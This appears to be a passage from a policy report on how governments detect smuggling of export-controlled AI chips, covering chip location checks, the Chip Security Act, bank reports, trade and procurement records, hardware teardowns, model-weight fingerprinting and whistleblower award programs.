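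The researchers recommended a central ping system, with physical inspections to follow up its leads. They said BIS should at first let companies choose their own method, then decide after a testing period whether to mandate one. They also recommended that a third party certified by BIS run the landmarks, because a chip company that checked its own customers would have a conflict of interest.

They also wanted one organization to be responsible for knowing where each chip is supposed to be, even after several changes of owner. This is hard because, as Feldgoise noted, a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. If each company keeps its own records, a landmark may show that a chip is in Thailand without anyone knowing whether it should be there. A chip registry under an international agreement would need the same records.

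### From a missed reply to a detected diversion

The most likely sign of a smuggled chip is that it stops responding to pings. A chip cannot respond when it is switched off or disconnected from the internet, so a regulator has to treat a missing response as a warning. Chips that have not been smuggled also fail to respond at times, for example during repairs or network failures, or because they are still in their boxes, like the H200s waiting in Hong Kong.

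Suppose a ping system covers a million chips abroad, of which smugglers have diverted 1 percent, or 10,000. All the diverted chips fail the check, and so do 2 percent of the other 990,000, or 19,800. The system flags 29,800 chips, and about a third of them are diverted. An officer who looked for a random flagged chip would find evidence of diversion about 34 times as often as one who looked for a random chip from the whole million.

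That would be a large improvement on choosing shipments with filters and spreadsheets. If the flagged chips were in groups of 100, officers would have about 300 places to visit, about a sixth of the number of post-shipment verifications BIS made in fiscal 2025. BIS could probably manage that. But if 20 percent of undiverted chips failed the check instead of 2 percent, the system would flag 208,000 chips at about 2,080 places, and fewer than one in 20 of those chips would be diverted. The value of a ping system depends heavily on how reliably undiverted chips reply, and only a large trial can show that.

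A flag from a location check is a lead and does not yet count as a detection. An officer who finds an empty rack in Johor Bahru learns that the chips are gone, but not who has them. If the owner refuses to let the officer in, the officer cannot confirm even that the chips are gone. Location checks could still shorten the detection lag. A system that pinged chips daily might flag a missing one within days, while an end-use check may come a year or more after the shipment.

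Some diversion involves no suspicious movement. *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, an essay in Tech Policy Press, gives the example of a chip in Singapore that could be running cloud services for an American company or training models for an intermediary with ties to China. A ping would give the same result in both cases. The example shows that location is a poor guide to who is using a chip, but it does not establish the essay's broader conclusion that tracking is not feasible at scale. To enforce the new controls on remote use, investigators would need customer and payment records.

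A ping would also miss a licensed Chinese buyer that passed its H200s to another firm in the same city, because the chips would still be within 20 miles of their declared location.

### The Chip Security Act

Supporters of location verification have tried since May 2025 to make it compulsory. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in the Senate, and a bipartisan group of eight introduced it in the House, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, the Senate version would have required a "chip security mechanism" on advanced AI chips before export. The bill would also have required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. That duty could matter as much as the technology, because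 a seller may hear of a problem long before the government does.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a looser version in March 2026. Commerce would have up to a year after the bill became law to require a mechanism that can reliably verify whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination, "to the maximum extent practicable". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists facility inspections, company attestations and pings as possible mechanisms.

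These options differ greatly in what they could detect. An attestation is the company's own statement about where its chips are, and someone willing to falsify export papers would presumably falsify that too. Inspections could work better, but the committee's version called only for "periodic" ones. Laiba Rehman (2026), a blogger without legal training, objected in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that inspectors need to arrive at random or on very short notice. The objection is sound, since advance notice already weakens BIS's end-use checks. Commerce could fix the problem in its regulations by choosing pings or requiring surprise visits.

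The committee's version would apply when a company exports a chip, reexports it or transfers it within a foreign country. Chips already abroad would not be covered unless they moved again through legal channels. Smugglers could keep trading these chips, which would lose value as newer ones appeared.

The bill is now close to becoming law. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defense bill on 8 December 2026, and that it includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips. The House could vote on it within days. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) lists the Chip Security Act among three export control bills in the package and reports that Congress is on track to pass them. Negotiators may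 have changed the details since March. If the bill becomes law this month with the one-year deadline intact, Commerce would have until December 2027 to impose the requirement.

Such an outcome looked unlikely a year earlier, in 2025, when Nvidia led a lobbying campaign, with White House support, that removed a similar chip measure from the defense bill. This time, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, cleared the way by approving the three bills shortly before a hearing on 3 December with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Questions about Nvidia's compliance and its sales to Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing, had made lawmakers of both parties more willing to act.

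### Is the technology ready?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Trade associations also argued that companies should validate the technology at global scale before any law requires it. CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, replied that nobody can test a system at global scale without first deploying it. The group also pointed to working prototypes on Nvidia's H100 chips and to Nvidia's statement that location verification software was "technically feasible to develop".

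Other evidence suggests that the basic function works. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist who has designed chips, said in May 2025 that much of the necessary technology was already in Nvidia's products. Independent experts interviewed by Reuters agreed. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, an IAPS guide by Avellar, describes several methods that governments could put in place in about a year, which matches the bill's deadline.

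Foster, who cosponsors the bill, gave a stronger account to MIT Technology Review in November 2026. He said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet the bill's requirements, Newsroom America reports. He recalled their reaction in technical discussions as "yeah, of course we can do this," but said they never put anything in writing. Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked about his account. The account relies on Foster's memory, and he has a stake in the bill, but it is consistent with what Nvidia has done since.

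Nvidia's public position on chip smuggling has changed. In May 2025, Huang told reporters that there was "no evidence" of smuggling of Nvidia's AI chips to China, according to The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track*. In December 2025, the company announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centers and can indicate which country the chips are in. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool. The results would be available for BIS audits, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). Three days later, Huang conceded to senators that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia's chips into China (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026).

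Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips and uses signal delay along with other data from the servers, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Location checks have therefore had some testing, but 100,000 chips is a small part of Nvidia's sales and less than an eighth of the number of AI chips that BIS approved for China alone. The customers who have installed the tool are probably among the least likely to smuggle. It could work well for them and still fail the harder test that matters for enforcement, which is an owner who tries to deceive it.

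The new requirement also has gaps. Voltgrid News reported that Nvidia gave no start date. A rule for neoclouds would also miss a front company that bought servers supposedly for its own use. Nvidia would be checking its own customers, which CSET advised against. Huang wrote in his testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), that no company can stop smuggling alone.

Foster wants to go further and plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require advanced chips to have a license to operate, verified before they could connect. A smuggled chip might then be useless to its buyer even if nobody learned where it was, so the rule could reduce diversion without raising the detection rate.

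## How do payments, trade records and recovered hardware expose diversion?

End-use and location checks are ways to find the goods themselves. A diverted shipment also leaves records, because someone has to pay for it, declare it to customs and often sign a contract. The hardware may later turn up in a product or a weapon. Investigators can use this evidence without the buyer's consent, though often only after the goods have arrived.

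### From the bank to the investigator

US banks must file suspicious activity reports with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that collects financial intelligence. A bank must file one if it has reason to suspect that an attempted or completed payment involves illegal funds, has no apparent lawful purpose or helps someone evade export controls.

Suppose a new customer in Hong Kong wires $3 million to an American electronics distributor. An analyst at the distributor's bank finds no website for the customer and no sign of what it does. If the analyst can't explain the payment, the bank files a report that names the parties and explains its suspicions. BIS can then compare those names with its own enforcement data and open an investigation or add to an existing one. The bank must keep its supporting documents for five years and give them to agents on request.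 The law firm Arnold & Porter (2023) warned banks that a grand jury subpoena may also follow.

The agent first has to find the report. Banks and other financial businesses filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal 2025, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025*, and most concern other crimes, such as fraud. FinCEN therefore asks banks to add a key term to any report about export controls. The term is "FIN-2022-RUSSIABIS" for Russia and "FIN-2023-GLOBALEXPORT" for the rest of the world.

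These terms come from three joint alerts by FinCEN and BIS. Two, in June 2022 and May 2023, dealt with Russia. The third, *FinCEN and the U.S. Department of Commerce’s Bureau of Industry and Security* (2023), covers evasion worldwide and lists AI chips and graphics processors among the goods that deserve scrutiny. It also gives banks a set of red flags, most of which also have an innocent explanation, as these examples show.

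| What the bank sees | Why it may point to diversion | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer has no website | It is a front company | It is a small or new trader |
| The product doesn't fit the buyer's business | The buyer is purchasing for someone else | The buyer is expanding |
| The buyer pays far above the market price | Forbidden customers pay a premium | The product is scarce |
| The payment suddenly comes through another country | The diverter has added a go-between | The buyer has changed banks |
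| The goods are addressed to a trading or logistics company | The paperwork hides the real user | The company handles freight for many clients |

### What the reports have produced

The best figures cover Russia. FinCEN's *Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data* identifies 333 reports that mentioned the Russia alerts between 28 June 2022 and 12 July 2023. Banks and similar deposit-taking institutions filed 96 percent of them. Financial institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal 2023, so roughly one report in 14,000 concerned export controls on Russia.

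The 333 reports described almost $1 billion in suspicious activity, but this is not the value of the diverted goods because the total includes attempted and unpaid transactions, and some reports amend or continue earlier ones. It may also include lawful trade that looked odd. Some of the transactions dated back to April 2016, so detection can lag by several years if a bank reviews a customer's history only after an alert.

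FinCEN says the reports have started new investigations, strengthened existing ones, and led to detentions, seizures and additions to the Entity List. It does not give numbers for these outcomes, so nobody outside the government can calculate how many reports it takes to produce one case.

Tax investigators publish better data. FinCEN reports that the criminal investigation branch of the Internal Revenue Service opened 11.7 percent of its fiscal 2025 investigations because of a bank filing, and that 88.6 percent of the cases it opened had at least one filing about the main subject. Bank filings therefore seem to add to tax cases far more often than they start them. Export cases could well follow the same pattern, but tax and money-laundering crimes are mainly about money, so banks are probably better at spotting them than a misdirected server. The same review gives FBI figures for terrorism,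 drugs, corruption and financial crime, but none for export controls.

### Why banks rarely see the goods

A wire transfer identifies the payer, the payee and the amount. It may include a short memo, but the memo doesn't have to give a model number or a final user. In most of the Russia reports, the transaction details did not specify the exact item, and the bank worked out only what industry the company was in.

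In one of FinCEN's examples, an American maker of parts for moving fluids received wire transfers from Russia between December 2021 and October 2022, and then from a company in Central Asia from October 2022 to January 2023. The change of payer, which a bank can see, suggests that a Russian customer had found a go-between. But the manufacturer may have lost one customer and gained another, and the payments alone cannot show which happened. An investigator would need the shipping papers to see whether the same parts were still being ordered, and other evidence to see where they went.

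Banks that finance a sale know more about the goods. Under a letter of credit, a bank promises to pay the seller once it receives agreed documents, usually including an invoice and proof of shipment. The bank can read a description of the goods but doesn't inspect them, so a false invoice will mislead the bank as easily as it misleads customs.

US banks can also see some payments between foreign companies, because many foreign banks handle dollars through accounts at American banks, called correspondent accounts. FinCEN found that payments for goods bound for Russia often passed through these accounts. A payment in yuan from a buyer in Shenzhen to a local reseller does not, so the banks that must report to FinCEN are likely to miss the last sale in a chain even when they handled the payment for the first.

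### How often is a red flag right?

FinCEN and BIS caution that no single red flag necessarily indicates wrongdoing. A worked example shows how large the problem can be.

Suppose companies export 100,000 shipments of controlled goods and smugglers divert 0.5 percent of them, or 500. A red flag marks 80 percent of the diverted shipments, or 400, and 2 percent of the 99,500 legitimate ones, or 1,990. About 17 percent of the 2,390 flagged shipments are therefore diverted.

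The general formula uses f for the base rate of diversion, c for the share of diverted shipments that the flag catches, and w for the share of honest shipments that it wrongly marks. The share of flagged shipments that are really diverted is

c × f / (c × f + w × (1 − f))

With the numbers above, that is 0.004 / (0.004 + 0.0199), or 16.7 percent. For the same flag, this percentage changes greatly with how common diversion is.

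| Base rate of diversion | Share of flagged shipments that are diverted |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4% |
| 0.5% | 17% |
| 5% | 68% |
| 10% | 82% |

A flag that is right 17 percent of the time is useful because a flagged shipment is 33 times as likely to be diverted as an average one. But five out of six flagged buyers are honest, and investigators have to check all of them to find the diverters. The 2,390 shipments flagged here outnumber all the end-use checks BIS completed in fiscal 2025. A bank faces a similar problem on a smaller scale and may decide it is cheaper to drop every customer with a red flag, which would hurt honest traders and push diverters to less careful banks.

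Requiring a second red flag reduces false alarms. If the second flag has the same error rates as the first and is independent of it, it catches 320 of the remaining 400 diverted shipments and wrongly marks only about 40 of the 1,990 honest ones. Of the shipments with both flags, 89 percent are then diverted, but 180 of the 500 diverted shipments are missed, up from 100. Real red flags are rarely independent, however. A small trader with no website is more likely than a large company to buy goods outside its usual line, whether or not it is honest, so a second flag adds less than in this calculation.

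The 80 percent is the hardest number to check because investigators can test a red flag only on diversions they already know about. Those may be the easiest to flag, so the same flag could catch a much smaller share of unknown diversions.

### Comparing trade records

Customs records, unlike most bank records, describe the goods. When one country exports a server to another, both normally record it, so analysts can compare the exporter's figures with the importer's. Suppose Taiwan reports $500 million of server exports to a neighboring country, and that country reports only $350 million of server imports from Taiwan. The missing $150 million of servers may have gone somewhere else.

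Such a gap can have innocent causes. Import values often include freight and insurance, while export values usually don't. Goods that leave in December may arrive in January. A country may also leave out goods that only pass through its ports, or record them under the country that made them instead of the one that shipped them. Gaps are also hard to interpret because the customs codes that countries share are broad, and an AI server can fall under the same code as an ordinary office server.

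Sudden changes in national trade totals can also suggest where to look for diversion, but they can't identify a diverter. If exports of servers to a country rise tenfold just after the United States restricts sales to its neighbor, some of the servers may be going to the neighbor, but they may also be going into new local data centers. An investigation of tariff evasion met the same difficulty. Trade patterns changed significantly after the duties took effect, but many Malaysian and Taiwanese companies were genuine manufacturers, according to IntelliNews' *China’s $303bn ‘shadow trade’ exposed as apparent Asia-wide tariff dodge network*.

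Records of single shipments can expose diversion. Data companies sell some countries' customs declarations, which typically name the sender and recipient, describe the goods and give their value. An analyst can search for a product name such as "H100", list the companies that imported it, and then check whether those companies exported something similar.

C4ADS, a Washington research group that traces illicit trade through public records, used this approach in a 2024 investigation with The New York Times. It found a Vietnamese company that appeared to be importing servers from Taiwan. The records for those servers mentioned restricted Nvidia chips. The company had also sent similar hardware to a recipient in Beijing. This is much stronger evidence of diversion than a jump in national exports, but it doesn't establish whether the hardware sent to Beijing was the same servers.

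### Fifty shipments

C4ADS (2026) followed up with a larger study on 9 September 2026, which combined Southeast Asian trade data with Chinese government records and corporate records. It identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. It also examined who owns Megaspeed, the Singapore-based chip buyer.

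The 50 shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, an average of $268,000 each. That is roughly the price of one server with eight H100s, so most of the shipments were probably small. Their total value was about 0.5 percent of the value of the servers in the Super Micro case.

The total of 50 shipments is small largely because C4ADS counted only chips that the records mentioned explicitly. A sender who writes "computer parts" on the form does not appear, and neither does one who ships through a country whose records are not for sale. The diverters it found were therefore those who were careless or saw no need to hide. C4ADS concluded that its findings "almost certainly understate" the volume of diverted chips, but its data cannot show whether the true number is ten or a thousand times higher.

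One advantage of trade records over targeted end-use checks is that an analyst can search every declaration in a database, including those of companies nobody suspects, with little extra work per shipment. If customs forms gave reliable model numbers, the search could cover a whole country's declared trade.

### What Chinese buyers publish

The other half of the C4ADS study starts with the buyers. Chinese universities, state companies and even military units publish notices of what they want to buy and which supplier won the contract. Many have named Nvidia chips in these notices, because a purchase that breaks American law does not necessarily break Chinese law.

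C4ADS studied contracts from 1 July 2025 to 15 January 2026 and found that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. The chips were often a few lines in large orders for many products. Regional resellers with no established license to sell Nvidia products handled many of the sales, according to C4ADS's fact sheet *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026).

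In one of the fact sheet's examples, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, awarded a contract that included four Nvidia A100s for a communications management platform. In another, Shanghai Maritime University issued a tender for two A800 chips and ten RTX 4090 gaming cards to control a container terminal remotely. The tender had not yet been awarded, so it shows only that the university wanted the chips. If C4ADS included those 12 in its total, the number bought would fall to 44.

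Some of the chips in the contracts may also have been imported legally. The A100 needed no license for most Chinese buyers before October 2022, and the A800 was legal to sell to them until late 2023. A reseller could have imported either one then and sold it from old stock in 2025, and the contract would look the same as one for a smuggled chip. C4ADS treats the contracts and the 50 shipments as separate routes, but some chips could be in both counts, so adding the two totals might count them twice.

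Larger collections of notices have the same weakness. Costello (2026), writing for the data company WireScreen, traced a network of 374 companies through more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records. Tom's Hardware, citing The New York Times, reported that military units tried to obtain Nvidia hardware in about 500 instances. But the records run from 2019 to 2025, and the first three years came before the chip controls. The 500 instances also include attempts to buy, so they are not a count of diverted shipments. They do show demand from nearly every branch of the Chinese military.

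The buyer's identity can show whether a chip was diverted when the chip's age cannot. Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does research on military aircraft and missiles, has been on the Entity List since 2001. It bought two H200s for 874,700 yuan (about $120,000) from a little-known Chinese supplier, according to AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026). The supplier might have obtained them from a licensed importer, since BIS had begun to approve H200 sales to China. But passing them to this university would still require a license that BIS normally refuses, so the sale was very probably diversion, even though nobody knows how the chips reached China.

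The procurement record was dated 21 October 2026, and Reuters published its findings three weeks later. That is much faster than an end-use check, but the record does not show when the chips were first diverted, so the full detection lag is unknown.

The university's cybersecurity school had also rented computing power, awarding two seven-month contracts in January 2026 for access to servers with eight H200s each. Reuters reviewed 26 procurement and corporate records from that year and found other institutions doing the same, AsiaOne reports. An analyst who counted only purchases would have found two H200s at the university and missed the 16 it could use remotely.

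Buyers who know that American researchers read their public notices can also leave out the chip's name or stop publishing, so fewer notices would not necessarily mean less diversion. Researchers can sometimes still identify a chip from its listed specifications, and reporters can ask Chinese sellers what they have in stock.

### Taking a processor apart

Recovered hardware is harder to dispute than paperwork. In October 2024, the Canadian company TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B, an AI processor from the Chinese company Huawei, and found a die (the piece of silicon that holds a chip's circuits) made by Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). TSMC had said it stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020 because of US export rules.

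In a teardown, engineers remove the processor's casing and photograph the silicon die under powerful microscopes. Each factory's process leaves recognizable features, such as the size and spacing of the transistors, so the engineers can often tell who made the die. They usually can't tell who ordered it, but the manufacturer can look for a match among the customer designs it keeps on file.

TechInsights told TSMC what it had found, and TSMC alerted the US government. The die matched one TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, and TSMC stopped supplying the company. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei. BIS added Sophgo to the Entity List in January 2025.

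Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies, according to CSIS. TSMC handled every order and knew the chip's design, but it was an outside company that discovered the diversion, after buying the finished product.

One processor was enough because Huawei sold the Ascend 910B in large numbers. When diverted dies go into a mass-produced processor, they end up in thousands of data centers, and anyone who can buy one of the processors can find a diverted die inside, whereas an inspector looking for a diverted machine tool has to find the one factory that has it. Teardown is therefore unusually good at detecting large diversions of parts that end up in products for sale. It would be of little use for finding a few hundred smuggled Nvidia chips in a private data center, because a laboratory could not buy one of them to examine.

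The TechInsights teardown also came after many of the diverted dies were already in use, since Chinese companies were buying the 910B in 2023. The discovery could stop further diversion through Sophgo but not recover the processors already delivered.

### Tracing parts from weapons

Investigators in Ukraine use a similar method on missiles, drones and radios left on the battlefield. They open the wreckage and photograph the markings on each electronic part. A serial number identifies a single item, a lot code identifies a batch, and a date code gives the approximate time of production. The investigators ask the manufacturer which distributor bought the item or batch, then ask that distributor who its customer was, and continue until they reach the diverter or someone who will not answer.

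Recovered hardware is much easier to trace to its buyer if it has a serial number. A manufacturer can identify who bought a numbered server, but a single batch of small chips may contain thousands of parts that went to dozens of customers, and a distributor may not record which batch each customer received. Cheap parts also change hands through brokers who keep few records, and a diverter can sand off the markings.

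In 2022, researchers at the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense think tank, examined 27 Russian weapons and military systems and found at least 450 kinds of foreign-made components, most of them from American companies. Only about 80 were subject to US export controls. The rest were ordinary electronics that a Russian company could have bought legally before the invasion, so an American chip in a Russian missile is not by itself evidence of diversion.

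Date codes on recovered components can show that they were made too recently to be old stock. Conflict Armament Research, a British organization that traces weapons, examined a North Korean missile that Russia had fired at Kharkiv on 2 January 2024. It documented more than 290 foreign electronic components, about three quarters of them linked to American companies. Production dates showed that North Korea could not have assembled the missile before March 2023. At least one part had therefore gone from a factory to North Korea, into a missile and on to Ukraine in about ten months. North Korea was under broad sanctions throughout, so the newer parts could not have been left over from a period of legal trade.

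In battlefield tracing, investigators see a part only after someone has fired the weapon. Tracing can identify a supplier and help governments stop the next order, but it can't give a detection rate, because the recovered wreckage is a small and uneven sample of the weapons Russia has built and excludes those it hasn't used.

### Traces in AI models

AI chips can leave evidence in the models trained on them. *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, published by Unemployment Labs in November 2026, examined the weights of Chinese models. Weights are the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and many Chinese companies publish theirs for anyone to download.

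Before training begins, a developer fills the model with random numbers. These depend on a starting value, called a seed, and on how the chip divides the work of generating them among its processor cores. Training changes the numbers but leaves traces of the originals. The researchers recovered those traces and searched about 6 trillion combinations of seeds and ways of dividing the work for ones that would reproduce them. The number of cores in the matching combination indicates the type of chip. Nvidia's B200 and B300 use 148 cores, and the GB200 and GB300 use 152.

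Six models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group matched these chips, which all belong to the restricted Blackwell generation. The strongest match for each model was between 49 and 1,385 sigma (a measure of how far a result stands out from random variation), while chance alone should produce a best match of about 8 sigma. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. These results make it very likely that the developers started the six models on Blackwell chips, and probable that they trained them on the same hardware.

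The chips may not have been in China, because a Chinese company could have rented them in a foreign data center. All six models also came out before the new US controls on remote use took effect. Unemployment Labs therefore does not claim that anyone violated export controls.

The researchers estimate that each training run used roughly 500 to 3,000 Blackwell chips for two to three months. Even the smallest run would have needed about nine times as many chips as C4ADS found in half a year of university contracts. To find out whether smugglers supplied the chips, investigators would have to look for rental agreements, customs records or the servers themselves.

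## How much do insiders, sellers and competitors report?

Payment and trade records can show that goods took a suspicious route, but investigators often need someone involved to explain why. That person may work for the smuggler, for a supplier that doubts an order, or for a competitor that lost a contract. A company may also report its own violation. BIS takes tips through an online form and a hotline, and its agents usually follow up by phone.

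### What people in the trade can see

An officer who visits a warehouse sees what the buyer has put there, but an employee may know that the servers on the shelves are dummies, that the real ones left last month, and who ordered the swap. Employees may also have messages that prove a manager acted willfully. *How Does the Government Learn About Export Violations?* (McVey, 2021), a lawyer's guide for exporters, describes disgruntled employees as a "surprisingly common" source of leads but gives no figures.

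Employees also have good reasons to keep quiet, since they may lose their jobs, and those who packed the boxes may fear prosecution. A clerk at a reseller in Malaysia may not know that American rules still apply to the goods.

Before anything ships, suppliers may notice that a buyer doesn't want installation, can't say how much power its data center has, or wants technical support in a different country. Freight companies can see even more. Fayhee, Dunlap and colleagues (2013) write in *Export Control Laws*, a Justice Department bulletin for prosecutors, that middlemen who route goods through a third country have a freight company there replace the inbound shipping records with new outbound ones. A clerk at the freight company may therefore see both sets of records, while customs officers at each end see only one.

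A supplier that reports a doubtful order loses a sale and may draw attention to its earlier sales to the same buyer. Refusing the order quietly is safer for the supplier but much less useful to BIS. If five distributors turn a buyer away and none reports it, a sixth may fill the order without knowing about the earlier refusals.

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule that took effect in November, requires chip exporters, foreign chip factories and data centers to investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers. Nvidia is also setting up a national security and global intelligence team, according to Martin (2026) in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. Companies will therefore hold more evidence of diversion, but BIS will benefit only if they report it.

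Competitors know what a product should cost and how long a license takes. If a rival delivers a controlled product in two weeks when a license normally takes two months, they may suspect that the rival never applied for one. But competitors rarely have the rival's documents, and they benefit if BIS investigates the rival, so their tips need more checking than an employee's. They may also stay silent because they sell to the same questionable buyers.

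Business disputes also produce tips. McVey describes customers, sales agents and opponents in lawsuits who report a violation to gain leverage. In one of his examples, a litigant threatens to go to BIS unless the other side settles. If the other side does settle, BIS may never hear about the violation.

### When companies report themselves

US rules do not generally require a company to tell BIS about its own export violations, but under penalty guidelines that BIS revised in September 2024, a voluntary disclosure halves the starting point for a civil fine. The reduction applies only if BIS receives the disclosure before the government learns about the violation from someone else. In the most serious cases, the starting point can be as high as the legal maximum, which for large sales is twice the value of the transaction. A company that illegally sold $10 million of servers could therefore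 face a starting point of up to $20 million if it stayed silent, or up to $10 million if it disclosed.

A company that discloses a violation pays half the fine it would face if caught. Disclosing is therefore cheaper on average than staying silent only if the chance of being caught is above 50 percent.

The Justice Department also treats companies more leniently if they come forward, which lowers that threshold. Suppose that a company which stays silent and is caught also faces a criminal penalty C, and that disclosure would avoid it. Silence then costs p × (F + C) on average, and disclosure is cheaper if

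p > F / (2 × (F + C))

If C is as large as F, the threshold falls to 25 percent. A smuggler who expects a 10 percent chance of being caught would still save money by keeping quiet. Companies also consider legal fees, their reputation and the risk of prison for managers, so the threshold for a well-known manufacturer is probably lower.

The threat of a tip can also prompt a disclosure. Paul Weiss' *Race to Report* describes how the Justice Department's leniency for companies and the Treasury's rewards for individuals work together. Once a manager suspects that an employee may report a violation, the chance of detection rises, and the company has a reason to disclose it first.

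Voluntary disclosure does little to expose deliberate smugglers. In *Detecting, Investigating and Prosecuting Export Control Violations*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Bauer and Bromley (2019) argue that measures that rely on a company's willingness to comply have almost no effect on those that set out to break the rules. The companies that disclose are more likely to resemble Bosch, which has a compliance department and a reputation to protect. The number of disclosures BIS receives in a year is therefore a poor measure of diversion, because a rise could simply mean that more companies had audited their paperwork.

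A disclosure may also begin with someone outside the company. In 2006 United Technologies, an American aerospace company, told the State Department that a subsidiary had exported software for a Chinese military helicopter, but only after an investor group asked about the subsidiary's role. The subsidiary pleaded guilty in 2012, and United Technologies agreed to pay more than $75 million. A count of cases by origin would probably attribute this one to the company, although the investors' question prompted the disclosure.

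### What the Treasury pays for

The Treasury runs a whistleblower program for money laundering and sanctions violations. FinCEN opened an online portal for tips in February 2026 and then proposed detailed rules for awards, which would come from a $300 million fund, according to McGuireWoods' *300 Million Reasons to Talk* (2026).

Under the proposal, a tip must lead to penalties of more than $1 million to earn an award, and the whistleblower would generally receive 10 to 30 percent of the money collected. FinCEN would normally pay the full 30 percent when it collects $15 million or less, according to FindKnowDo's *FinCEN Proposes Whistleblower Program for AML and Sanctions Violations*. A tip that led to a $5 million penalty would normally earn $1.5 million if FinCEN collected the full amount. People who learned of the violation through compliance or audit work would generally have to wait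 120 days before reporting it to FinCEN. The people who know most about a smuggling scheme have often taken part in it. Whistleblowers would get no immunity for their own part in a scheme, but would lose the award only if a court convicted them, according to Mondaq's *FinCEN Proposes Rule Implementing Treasury Whistleblower Incentives and Anti-Retaliation Protections*.

The program's main weakness for detecting diversion is that it does not cover violations of the Commerce Department's export controls (Debevoise, *FinCEN Proposes Whistleblower Program to Encourage Tips on Anti-Money Laundering*, 2026). A tip about diversion can still earn an award if the scheme also involved money laundering or a sanctions violation, and if the Treasury or the Justice Department acts on it. Diversion and money laundering overlapped in the jig grinder case, in which the defendant went to prison for money laundering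 conspiracy. But a BIS fine alone does not qualify, so even if an employee's tip had led to Applied Materials' $252 million settlement with BIS, the Treasury program would not have paid that employee an award.

BIS may still benefit from the program. The proposed rule would let FinCEN share tips with BIS and foreign law enforcement, according to Mayer Brown (2026).

### The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act

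Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced a bill in April 2025 to create a similar program at BIS. The program would cover every kind of export that BIS controls.

Under the U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2026), a whistleblower could report through a secure website or anonymously, perhaps through a lawyer. BIS would have 60 days to decide whether the report was credible, and would have to open a formal investigation if it was. If the tip led to a fine, the whistleblower could receive 10 to 30 percent of the money collected, but might have to reveal their identity to BIS first. An award from the Applied Materials settlement would have been between $25 million and $76 million.

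The bill would let foreigners claim awards, which is essential because most resale happens abroad. It accepts original analysis as well as inside knowledge, so a researcher who found diversion in customs records could qualify if BIS did not already know about it. Employees who suffered retaliation could sue in a US court for their old job and twice their lost pay, but this would be of little use to a warehouse worker whose employer operates only in Malaysia.

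In June 2026, Representative Tom Kean proposed a somewhat stronger version as an amendment to the annual defense bill (Kean 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*).

| | Senate version | Kean's version |
|---|---|---|
| Is an award guaranteed? | No, BIS may pay one | Yes, if the fine exceeds $1 million |
| Awards for related cases brought by other agencies | No | Possible |
| Protection for employees who have told only their employer | Unclear | Yes |
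| Money the award fund can keep from year to year | Enough for outstanding awards | At least $100 million |

The difference between "may" and "must" matters because an employee who risks a career needs to know that BIS will pay, and under the Senate version BIS could decline even after a successful case. Both versions also base awards on fines alone. If agents seized a smuggler's servers but BIS imposed no fine, the person who told them where to look would have no claim to an award.

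The bill has broad support but is not yet law. According to FastDemocracy's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025), the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version by 43 votes to 1 in April 2026. The Senate passed its own version unanimously in May. The Business Times lists three other export control bills among the contents of the House's final defense bill, but not this one. The House could still pass the Senate's text separately. If it doesn't before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill.

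### Rewards depend on who can pay

A whistleblower gets a share of what BIS collects, so the reward depends on how much the violator can pay. Suppose an employee at an American server maker and an employee at a small Malaysian reseller each report a $50 million diversion by their employer. BIS could fine either company up to $100 million. If the server maker pays the maximum fine, its employee receives between $10 million and $30 million. If BIS can collect only $500,000 from the reseller, the reseller's employee receives between $50,000 and $150,000.

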